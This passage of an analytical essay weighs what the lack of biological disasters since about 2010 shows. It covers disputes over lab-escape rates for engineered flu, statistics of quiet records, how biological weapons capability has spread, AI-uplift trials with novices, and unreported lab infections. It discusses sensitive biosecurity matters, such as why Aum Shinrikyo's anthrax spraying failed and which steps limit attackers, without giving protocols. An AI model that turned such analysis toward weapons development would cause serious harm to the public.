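Fouchier also appealed to the safety record. He wrote that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, and that more than a century of flu research had produced no recorded releases, with the possible exception of the 1977 Russian flu, which some people attribute to a laboratory accident.

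Lipsitch and Inglesby answered Fouchier on the same day in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objecting first to his treatment of zero infections. After *n* lab-years without an infection, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*, but Fouchier had used only 1/*n*. If the true rate were 1/*n*, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no infections, so a clean record hardly excludes that rate. With 2,044 lab-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% he was disputing. Even that limit is too low, because many of those lab-years did not involve work with viruses at biosafety level 3. If only half of them did, the limit would be 0.29%.

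Workers have caught viruses in high-containment laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) mentions laboratory outbreaks of SARS in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004.

They also objected to the adjustments, calling the factor of 10 arbitrary. Some of the workers behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing it again for vaccines and drugs counted the same protection twice. They thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious at best, not a hundred times. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recently had three incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of a level-3 laboratory, believing it was harmless or uncontaminated, and the laboratory's airtight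 cabinets could not protect anyone who unknowingly opened it elsewhere.

That last objection weakens Fouchier's calculation more than any dispute over a single factor. Multiplying the safeguards together assumes that they fail independently, but one mislabelled tube can get past the cabinet, the training, the drugs and the quarantine at the same time. Such mistakes may be rare, but they surely happen more than once in several billion years, and the overall risk is at least as high as the risk from these mistakes, however many safeguards are included in the calculation.

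In April 2015 Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, joined in from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington. He asked what "once in a million years" meant. If the annual risk is one in a million, the chance of at least one event in a million years is 63%, which is neither certainty nor an even chance. More usefully, he wanted to count every laboratory that did such work. For *n* laboratories over *y* years, each with an annual probability *P* of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is

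*E* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^*yn*.

Klotz used the CDC's accident reports to estimate *P* at 0.2% per laboratory per year. Unlike Lipsitch and Inglesby's similar figure, this one counts infections that went undetected or unreported and so might have reached the community. At that rate, thirty laboratories working for ten years would have a 45% chance of at least one escape. At Fouchier's rate of one in a million, the chance would be 0.03%.

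In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) said that just over a handful of laboratories did this work, rather than thirty, and that he hoped to have solid conclusions in less than a million years. But he conceded that his factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

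Lipsitch and Inglesby were right about the statistics, and Fouchier made some concessions. He still had a fair point, because their 0.2% came entirely from infections with pathogens other than viruses, in laboratories with fewer precautions than his. It is hard to believe that the extra precautions achieved nothing, but nobody had measured their effect.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific made a separate assessment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) used its figures to calculate a chance of about 1.8 in 100,000 that ten laboratories would start a pandemic in ten years. Per lab-year, that is more than 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate and thousands of times higher than Fouchier's highest.

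### What 210 quiet lab-years can distinguish

In the more than ten years since that exchange, nobody has publicly shown that an engineered flu virus escaped from any of these laboratories. Is that enough to settle the argument?

To interpret a count of zero disasters, we need to know how many lab-years of work it covers. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz (2019) searched the abstracts of papers from 2012 to 2018 and found at least fourteen institutions that had made or studied the most worrying flu viruses. If all fourteen had worked without a break for fifteen years, the total would be 210 lab-years. This is probably an overestimate, because Klotz's search also covered human strains from past pandemics, Fouchier counted far fewer laboratories, and the funding pause interrupted some of the work. But the search would have missed unpublished research.

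By the rule of three, 210 lab-years without an escape give an upper limit of 3/210, or 1.4%, per lab-year. Every estimate in the 2014 and 2015 dispute is below that. Klotz's 2019 paper also updated his escape rate, using two sets of US accident reports. The reports on select agents included 10 to 14 escapes in 4,067 institution-years, and those collected by NIH included 13 escapes in 458 to 812 institution-years. The final column below gives the chance that 210 lab-years would pass without the event if the estimate were right.

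| Estimate | Event | Rate per lab-year | Chance of none in 210 lab-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, own laboratory | Infection | 0.0001% | 99.98% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | Pandemic | 0.01% | 98% |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | Pandemic | 0.1% | 81% |
| Klotz, 2015 | Escape | 0.2% | 66% |
| Klotz, 2019, select agent reports | Escape | 0.25% to 0.34% | 60% to 48% |
| Klotz, 2019, NIH reports | Escape | 1.6% to 2.8% | 3% to 0.2% |

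Klotz's rate of 0.2% is 2,000 times Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Fouchier's figure is for infections, but it can also serve as his upper limit for escapes, because an escape through an infected worker cannot be more common than an infection. The chance of seeing no escapes is about 0.66 under Klotz's rate and 0.9998 under Fouchier's, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Someone who thought the two men equally likely to be right should now give Fouchier about a 60% chance. A single confirmed escape would have favoured Klotz by about 1,600 to 1.

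The record seems to count against the NIH figures, at least for these laboratories. Klotz could not explain why they were so much higher. Four of the thirteen NIH cases were latent tuberculosis, in which the worker carries the bacterium without falling ill, and many of the institutions may have begun reporting only when something serious happened. But Klotz defines an escape as an infection that went undetected or unreported, so an engineered virus could have escaped, infected one or two people and died out without anyone knowing.

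A pandemic would be much harder to miss, but it should also be much rarer. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest rate, 0.1% per lab-year, fourteen laboratories would cause a pandemic about once in 71 years on average, compared with Fouchier's estimate of about one natural flu pandemic every 30 years. Research that added so much to the natural risk would be very hard to defend, yet it would have had an 81% chance of causing no pandemic in 210 lab-years. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take 3,000 lab-years without a pandemic, or 214 years of work by the same fourteen laboratories. Ruling out 0.01% per lab-year would take them more than two thousand years.

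Premise 3 holds only if ineffective oversight makes a pandemic much more likely than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. Even at the highest of their rates, the chance of at least one pandemic was 19%, but those rates come from laboratories that had to follow the select agent rules. If ineffective oversight multiplied the rate by ten, their highest rate would rise to 1% per lab-year and the chance of a disaster to 88%. Premise 3 would then hold, and the absence of a disaster would favour effective oversight by almost 7 to 1. With their lowest rate multiplied by ten, the chance of a disaster is still only 19%, and its absence favours effective oversight by about 1.2 to 1. Nobody has measured how much ineffective oversight raises the rate, and the starting rates are themselves uncertain by a factor of ten.

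Including more kinds of research does not help much. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) took Gryphon's range for accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens, doubled it to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. That gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Even at the top of the range, the chance of fifteen years without such a pandemic would be 89%.

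### When one event outweighs all the others

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often an event happens, but not on how severe it is. For some kinds of harm, severity matters more than frequency.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wealth is an example. Adding one billionaire to a sample of a hundred adults would greatly raise their average wealth, while adding any one person would barely change their average height. In the most heavy-tailed cases, a handful of the largest events account for most of the total.

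In an invented set of a thousand accidents, 900 kill ten people each, 90 kill a thousand each, nine kill 100,000 each and one kills ten million. Accidents a hundred times as deadly are roughly ten times as rare. The worst accident causes 91% of the roughly 11 million deaths. Someone who observes a random hundred of these accidents has about a 90% chance of missing it. The average is 11,000 deaths per accident, but only 1,000 if the worst one is left out. Most observers would therefore underestimate the danger, even with a hundred accidents and every death correctly recorded.

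Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has the same feature. Its average of 2,000 deaths per lab-year comes from a pandemic that kills 20 million people in one lab-year out of 10,000, with no pandemic deaths in the other 9,999.

The record of biological terrorism has the same weakness, although it does include attacks. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, counted 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue of terrorist incidents, or about two every three years. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injured, 751 people, fell ill in a single campaign in 1984, when members of a religious commune in Oregon put *Salmonella* in restaurant salad bars.

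The 33 attacks killed only nine people in fifty years, and none killed a large number. Applying the rule of three again, the upper limit on the share of attacks that would kill a large number is about 9%. At two attacks every three years, that would allow one mass killing roughly every 17 years. The true rate is probably much lower, but showing that would take other evidence, such as how hard these weapons are to make.

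War provides a longer record. No war since 1945 has come close in size to the two world wars, and some scholars regard this "long peace" as a lasting change in how states behave. Aaron Clauset (2018) tested this idea in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, using data on wars from 1823 to 2003. In his models, wars break out at a constant average rate and their sizes always come from the same heavy-tailed distribution. Quiet periods like the one since 1945 were not unusual in these models. He calculated that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

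Clauset allows that states may well have changed, but the peace since 1945 is too short to show it. He also had almost two centuries of wars from which to estimate how often large ones occur, while synthetic biology has fewer than sixteen years since the commission's report and no major incidents to estimate from.

### Why cars are easier to test

A clean record can be more informative when there is a well-measured rate to compare it with. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had such a rate when they asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. As Zhao and colleagues recount, US drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate.

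Zhao and colleagues reworked the figure using conservative Bayesian inference, with a design target of cars a hundred times safer than a human driver. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the cars met the target would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10% sure would need 476 million. Despite this large difference, either assessor could collect enough miles to reach a conclusion.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Ten thousand cars would take less than seven weeks. The cars also have informative minor crashes long before anyone dies. The main difficulty is that engineers keep updating the software, so the early miles were driven by a somewhat different car, which is another form of premise 5.

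None of this applies to engineered flu. A company can learn about its cars sooner by putting more of them on the road, and a fatal crash kills a few people. To collect 3,000 lab-years in fifteen years, governments would need 200 laboratories working on the most dangerous flu viruses. If the risk of starting a pandemic were as high as 0.1% per lab-year, there would be a 95% chance of at least one pandemic over that period.

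## Capability that spread more slowly than forecast

The fourteen institutions in the flu calculation could already do the dangerous work, but much of the alarm about synthetic biology concerned people who could not yet do it. Forecasters expected hobbyists, students and terrorists to be building pathogens outside professional laboratories soon. Almost sixteen years without a disaster would be remarkable if they were right, because thousands of people whom the rules barely touched could have caused one. Oversight had much less danger to contain if the forecasters were wrong.

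### Forecasts that came due

In December 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, made one of the few forecasts with a deadline. The commissioners warned that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. They thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) includes this warning and many like it.

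The deadline passed without a mass-casualty attack by terrorists using either kind of weapon. The commissioners had forecast an attack only if the world failed to act, and the US government did spend heavily, by one estimate more than $70 billion on civilian biodefence after 2001. But Graham and Talent could hardly have credited that spending with preventing an attack, because their 2011 report card concluded that the country was still unprepared for a large biological attack.

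The absence of an attack up to 2013 is only weak evidence that the commissioners were badly wrong. "More likely than not" could mean a probability of 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of no attack. A sceptic who put the probability of an attack at 5% would have given a 95% chance of none. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.45, so the lack of an attack only about doubles the odds that the sceptic was right rather than the commissioners.

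Forecasts about capability are easier to check than forecasts of attacks, because they don't depend on anyone deciding to attack. In 2007 a report by the J. Craig Venter Institute suggested that in ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to obtain it any other way. That did not come true. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, writes that making a known agent is usually still vastly harder than finding it in nature, with smallpox as the main exception.

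Rob Carlson, an early promoter of synthetic biology, wrote in 2003 that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and he was partly right. By 2014 the main network of amateur biologists had more than 2,000 members. But far fewer regularly did experiments, and most of those who did used shared community laboratories. The more sophisticated projects tended to come from trained biologists.

Carlson's well-known curves showed the price of synthetic DNA falling, and many people assumed it would keep falling until anyone could afford to make a virus. Jefferson and colleagues found that the price stayed at about 30 US cents per base pair between 2008 and 2014. Their main objection to the forecast was that a stretch of DNA is not a working virus, so cheaper DNA since then would not be enough to make the forecast correct.

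Some officials spoke as if the capability had already spread. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, told members of the treaty that bans biological weapons that college-level chemistry and biology were enough to make a crude but effective one. She acknowledged that some people abroad already doubted the danger because there had been no mass attack or major outbreak so far, but said the warning signs were too serious to ignore.

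Such warnings are older than synthetic biology. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) sets out a stock argument in which "Technology X" makes it easier and cheaper for terrorists to produce a dangerous pathogen, and easier to hide while doing so, so supposedly they will probably use it. Writers could apply the 1970s version, about recombinant DNA, to synthetic biology or gene editing with few changes. A forecast that has failed for several technologies deserves less trust when it is made about the next one, although it could still come true.

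### Five myths and the skill behind them

Jefferson and colleagues blame the poor forecasts on five "myths", a word they use for misleading assumptions that may contain some truth:

- Synthetic biology is removing the need for skill, which makes biology easier for terrorists to exploit.
- Amateur biologists could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment.
- Cheap synthetic DNA will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
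- Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
- Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill huge numbers of people.

Their answer to the first three relies mainly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Some of it could go into a manual if anyone thought to mention it, but much of it is physical. A group of amateurs in Manchester who tested a home-made machine for copying DNA found that the hardest part was using a pipette, and the more experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn.

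Other tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have different specialities. One student in iGEM, an annual competition in which students engineer living cells, hoped to combine computer modelling with laboratory work but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. The team split into specialists.

Professionals need hands-on skill too. The social scientist Kathleen Vogel interviewed the researchers who synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and found that one of the hardest steps depended on a craft-like technique. Their published protocols did not indicate how difficult it was.

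As for radically new pathogens, Jefferson and colleagues point out that the scientists behind the ferret experiments tried for some time to design an airborne flu virus, without success, and did not choose the mutations that eventually produced one. Soviet weapons scientists who gave a bacterium one useful property often found that it had lost another.

Jefferson and colleagues argue that past bioterrorists wanted panic and disruption more than deaths, but *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* counts Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attacks as attempts at mass killing, which makes the fifth myth harder to dismiss. The cult better supports another point Jefferson and colleagues make, that producing an organism is a long way from producing a weapon, since it had money and a well-equipped laboratory and still failed to make anyone ill with anthrax.

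All this explains why amateurs were struggling in 2014, but it doesn't show that they always will. In 2009, two political scientists described synthetic biology as a well-funded "assault" on the need for tacit knowledge. If the field succeeds in turning biology into engineering, more of the work should become routine. Jefferson and colleagues reply that aircraft engineers use standard parts, yet the public still can't build airliners. They also admit that researchers in their own discipline, the social study of science, have an interest in stressing complexity.

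### Motive and means

An attacker needs a reason to choose biology as well as the ability to use it. The biosecurity professionals Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* told her that biological weapons are bad weapons. Nobody can aim a virus or control its timing, and an attacker who vaccinates his own side first will probably give himself away. Someone who wants to kill people or frighten a government can usually do it faster and more cheaply with a bomb or a gun.

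Olvera also reports two experts' estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and ended with 6,000 to 10,000 people, or up to three times as many if he included companies. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but applied stricter tests and ended with 40 to 70. He assumed that one in ten had the most difficult know-how, that one laboratory in ten had the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred could work there unsupervised for long enough.

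With companies included, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which is enough to change whether the absence of attacks is surprising. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 capable people would carry out a major attack in any given year. If there are 20,000 capable people, we should expect 0.2 attacks a year, or three in fifteen years, and the chance of no attack in that time is about 5%. If there are 50 capable people, that chance is over 99%.

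The absence of attacks suggests that capable people are either fewer or less murderous than the first case assumes, but it can't show which.

### Multiplying the steps

Montague reached his low number by multiplying several fractions together. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, made a more general model of the same kind, to find out whether a large number of weak actors is more dangerous than a few powerful ones. An actor has to get through *N* steps between forming an intention and causing a biological event. If the steps are independent, the probability of success is

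*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability of getting through one step.

They assume that power is very unequal, with many weak actors and few strong ones. An actor's chance at each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply for those in the middle and levels off for the strongest.

In a hypothetical baking competition, a hundred amateurs and one professional each try to make an elaborate wedding cake, and a single mistake ruins a cake. An amateur has a 50% chance of getting each step right, and the professional has a 95% chance.

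| Number of steps | Chance that one amateur succeeds | Cakes expected from 100 amateurs | Cakes expected from the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 0.86 |

If the recipe has ten steps, the professional is expected to make about six times as many cakes as all the amateurs combined, but if it has three, the amateurs are expected to make nearly all of them.

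*Who Should We Fear More* describes the same pattern for biological events. The likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most. Suppose an amateur baking a decorated cake has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps and a 1% chance at the tenth, making the sugar flowers. Buying ready-made icing would make one of the easy steps certain, but would raise his overall chance by only a ninth. A machine that raised his chance with the flowers to 10% would make him ten times as likely to succeed. Sceptics think cheap DNA is more like the icing, because it helps with a step that was already relatively easy.

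Multiplying the average amateur's chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent, which is questionable here, as it was in Fouchier's calculation of laboratory risk. People who are good at one step are often good at the others, so this method underestimates the best amateurs' chances. An actor may also skip most of the steps, for instance by stealing a finished pathogen.

Montague argues that finding out how a new organism will spread in the outside world is tens of thousands, or even tens of millions, of times harder than the steps before it. He says nobody can predict this from the organism's genes, so a developer would need slow, expensive testing that only a well-funded programme could attempt. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says saw weak actors as the greater danger, although they name powerful actors as the likelier perpetrators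 in their abstract. His figures are theoretical, since nobody has measured how hard the step is, and they apply only to novel agents with very large effects.

### Professionals who could already do it

The slow spread of skill among amateurs is no reason to worry less about professionals, who had already rebuilt poliovirus and the 1918 flu virus before the commission met in 2010. Jefferson and colleagues accept that well-resourced laboratories could recreate viruses that were otherwise hard to obtain, but they dispute that someone in a garage could do the same.

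Professional laboratories can also cause a disaster by accident. That requires only the capability and a mistake, so the scarcity of motivated terrorists does not lower the risk from the flu laboratories.

Deliberate misuse can also come from professionals. According to the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after ratifying the treaty that banned such weapons. The same report explains that the select agent rules are mostly based on the assumption that a malicious person would prefer to steal a pathogen from a laboratory. Such a thief, or an employee who already has access to the laboratory, skips many of the steps in Sandberg and Nelson's chain.

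*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that most of the participating Swiss life scientists considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some argued that the tools had been available for years and that research-related misuse had produced only one large case, the anthrax letters of 2001. The scientists came from more than thirty academic institutes, only one of which reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour, though participants said their strict biosafety measures covered many of the same concerns. They worked in the sort of institution where the capability already existed, and their confidence rested partly on the small number of known cases.

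### Novices with and without AI

Until recently, most of the evidence about amateurs came from interviews and observation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. There was reason to think they could, because OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

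The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on harmless tasks that modelled the stages of building a virus from its sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions.

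In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. So few people finished that the result does not show the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. An experiment with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

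Hong and colleagues found some signs that language models helped with the intermediate steps. People with the models got further through the tasks, and a later analysis of the combined results estimated that the models increased success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with the models lost some faith in them, while people without them grew more convinced that they were missing something.

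Forecasters had again overestimated success. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report that the respondents forecast 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with language models.

However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow human cells in a dish, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This result goes against the sceptics, since a patient beginner with a video seems able to pick up at least some tacit knowledge. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from outside, and never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The 6.6% success rate in those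 conditions would be far too high an estimate for someone working in a garage.

The trial is also more than a year old, and models have improved since. The effect is already much larger on computer-based tasks, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review covering both studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

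Developers have published their own assessments of newer models in documents called system cards. In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model gave "limited" help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons. Sonnet 5 was not the company's most capable model, so this is weak evidence about the strongest ones. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but if a critical failure means an error serious enough to ruin the attempt, a typical attempt using Mythos Preview would still have failed.

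As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' with this year's models. Such a trial might not settle the matter, since novices may be the wrong people to test. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to test many more designs than before. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the actors who gain from such tools would be those who already had the best chance of success.

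### How growth shortens a record

If capability does spread, recent years contain more exposure than early ones, and a long record without a disaster may be weak evidence of safety. To illustrate how much growth matters, suppose the number of capable actors doubles every three years and, for simplicity, stays constant within each three-year period. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the trial gives no sign of such rapid growth among novices.

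| Period | Capable actors, relative to years 13–15 | Exposure, in years at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 1/16 | 0.2 |
| Years 4–6 | 1/8 | 0.4 |
| Years 7–9 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Years 10–12 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Years 13–15 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total for 15 years** | | **5.8** |
| Years 16–18 | 2 | 6 |

The fifteen years without a disaster therefore involved about as much exposure as six years at the latest level, and the next three years add as much exposure as the whole record. If the number grew smoothly instead of in jumps, the fifteen years would equal only about four at the latest level, and the next three would still add as much exposure as all fifteen.

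The rule of three shows how much growth in the number of actors weakens this evidence. If the number had been constant, fifteen years without a disaster would put an upper limit of 3/15, or one every five years, on the rate. With the growth in the table, those years are equivalent to only 5.8 at the latest level, so the limit is 3/5.8, or about one every two years. In the next three years, when there are twice as many actors, it rises to about one a year. The absence of disasters alone could not rule out that rate, which most people would consider absurdly pessimistic.

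The more slowly the number of capable actors grew, the less that growth weakens the evidence from a disaster-free record. If the number doubled every ten years, fifteen years without a disaster would provide about as much evidence as nine years at the final number. Counting actors can also overstate the danger, because the newest are likely to be the least skilled and have a poor chance of completing the hardest step. On the other hand, if better tools let each expert do more, exposure grows even when the number of experts doesn't.

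### Credit for a danger that did not arrive

The slow spread of capability weakens the case that oversight prevented disasters, at least those caused by amateurs and terrorists, because oversight cannot have stopped many attacks if hardly anyone was able and willing to carry one out. Screening DNA orders may have added an obstacle, but pipetting and aiming biological weapons are difficult for reasons unrelated to regulation. For accidents in professional laboratories, premise 3 remains open, because those laboratories had the capability and the dispute over accident rates is unresolved.

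The evidence since 2010 mostly supports the commissioners' judgement that few people could build a virus from its sequence, which strengthens the case that proportionate oversight succeeded. Because the commissioners stated this judgement in advance, they deserve more credit for it than for the absence of disasters since. The judgement justifies light rules for amateurs better than it justifies gaps in the rules for well-equipped private laboratories, which had the money and could hire people with the skill.

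The slow spread of capability does not justify keeping the same rules indefinitely. Oversight that suits a country where fifty people could carry out a biological attack may be much too loose for one where twenty thousand could, and the number could rise for years before anyone attacked. Governments could detect such a rise sooner by repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with newer AI models, and with trained biologists as well as novices.

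## Incidents nobody saw and accidents that nearly happened

A record without disasters may mean that none happened, or that people missed the ones that did. The calculations about engineered flu mostly used the count of zero without adjusting for missed incidents. That relies on premise 2 of the argument from a quiet record, that we would know about a major incident if one had happened. For us to know, somebody has to notice that something is wrong and somebody has to trace it to its cause. The detection probability is the chance that both steps succeed.

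### Anthrax over Tokyo

In the summer of 1993, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo pumped a liquid containing anthrax bacteria to the roof of their eight-storey building in the Kameido district of Tokyo and sprayed it over the neighbourhood. According to *Aum Shinrikyo*, an account of the cult's weapons programme, police and journalists reported foul smells, brown steam and some dead pets. Nobody realised this was an attack. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* recounts that the anthrax releases became known only when police investigated the cult for its 1995 sarin gas attack on the Tokyo underground.

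Someone collected a sample of the liquid in 1993, but the tests described in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) took place between 1999 and 2001. The sample still contained live anthrax bacteria of the animal vaccine strain that cult members had named in their testimony. A 1999 survey looked for people who might have caught anthrax from the release and found none. *Anthrax revisited* reports that the Japanese authorities uncovered only a small fragment of the cult's biological programme.

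The attack was easy to miss because it failed. Jefferson and colleagues note that the sprayers made large droplets, which spread anthrax poorly, and that the concentration of spores in the liquid was at least 100,000 times too low. A successful attack would have filled hospitals with anthrax patients, and doctors would have recognised the disease. The public record is therefore much more likely to include successful attacks than failed ones.

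The Global Terrorism Database records 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, but it can't include failed attempts that nobody noticed. If there were many of these, more people have tried to use biological weapons than the database shows, but a smaller share of them succeeded.

### The needle that nobody heard about

Laboratory accidents can also stay hidden simply because the person involved says nothing. In September 2016 a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis was working alone on a Saturday with mice that carried an engineered strain of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause long-lasting arthritis. After she injected a mouse, the needle went through both pairs of gloves and grazed her finger. She saw no blood, washed her hands and went home without telling anyone.

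The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* reports that a student infected in a lab accident involving a needle developed a fever four days later, followed by a rash, and spent a night in hospital. She told her supervisor about the accident only after she fell ill. A state laboratory confirmed the infection, and she recovered within days.

Chikungunya virus levels in the blood peak one to four days after infection, so she was going about her life when a mosquito could most easily have picked up the virus from her. A mosquito species that can carry it was abundant in southern Missouri that year. The chikungunya expert Scott Weaver told The Intercept that the risk of onward spread was not zero but was very small, partly because Americans spend so much time indoors.

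The university reported the infection to NIH, but the public learned of it only when journalists obtained NIH's files under the Freedom of Information Act. A regulator can therefore know about an incident that is missing from the public record, which people cite when they say nothing has gone wrong.

Her case is one of eleven that Klotz (2019) collected in *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"*. He searched reports to NIH from level-3 laboratories between 2004 and 2017 for infections that workers had at first failed to notice or report. Nobody could establish the cause of eight of the eleven. Klotz's paper on the flu laboratories counts thirteen such infections, and The Intercept counts eight.

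Six of the infections were discovered only through blood or skin tests. In one laboratory, a yearly blood test found signs of Q fever, a bacterial disease, in three workers who had no symptoms and remembered no accident. The university did not accept that they had caught it at work. Klotz thinks it highly unlikely that three people who studied the bacterium would all have caught it somewhere else. Laboratories that don't test their staff for the organisms they handle would have missed all six infections. That is why *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* examines whether regular testing could reduce the risk of a dangerous escape.

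The biologist Sam Telford objected, in a comment on Klotz's article, that few of these infections pass directly between people. He is right that a worker with tularaemia, one of the diseases on the list, poses almost no danger to others. The list is better evidence of how often infections go unnoticed than of how often they endanger the public.

### Who has to be told

Two sets of US rules require laboratories to report accidents, and they cover different things. The table follows Klotz's description of the rules in 2019.

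| | NIH Guidelines | Select agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Institutions with NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Laboratories registered to hold a listed pathogen or toxin |
| To whom | NIH's Office of Science Policy | Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture |
| What they report | Accidents with organisms that contain recombinant DNA, including minor spills in level-3 laboratories | Thefts, losses and releases, including possible exposures of workers |
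| A spill in a level-3 room when the worker's protective equipment holds | Report required | No report required, as Klotz reads the guidance |
| How complete the reports are, in Klotz's view | Patchy | Probably fairly complete |

An accident with an engineered strain of H5N1 bird flu could fall under both NIH's rules and the select agent rules. One with engineered tuberculosis bacteria would fall only under NIH's, because tuberculosis is not a select agent. A private company with no federal money would not have to report an accident under either set of rules if the engineered organism was not on the select agent list. Canada oversees all its pathogen research through a single centre.

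Even where the rules apply, institutions don't always follow them. In 2015 the University of Minnesota told NIH about four accidents that it should have reported earlier, one of them from 2013. It discovered the omission when a journalist asked its biosafety committee for information. Another institution reported a breach six years late.

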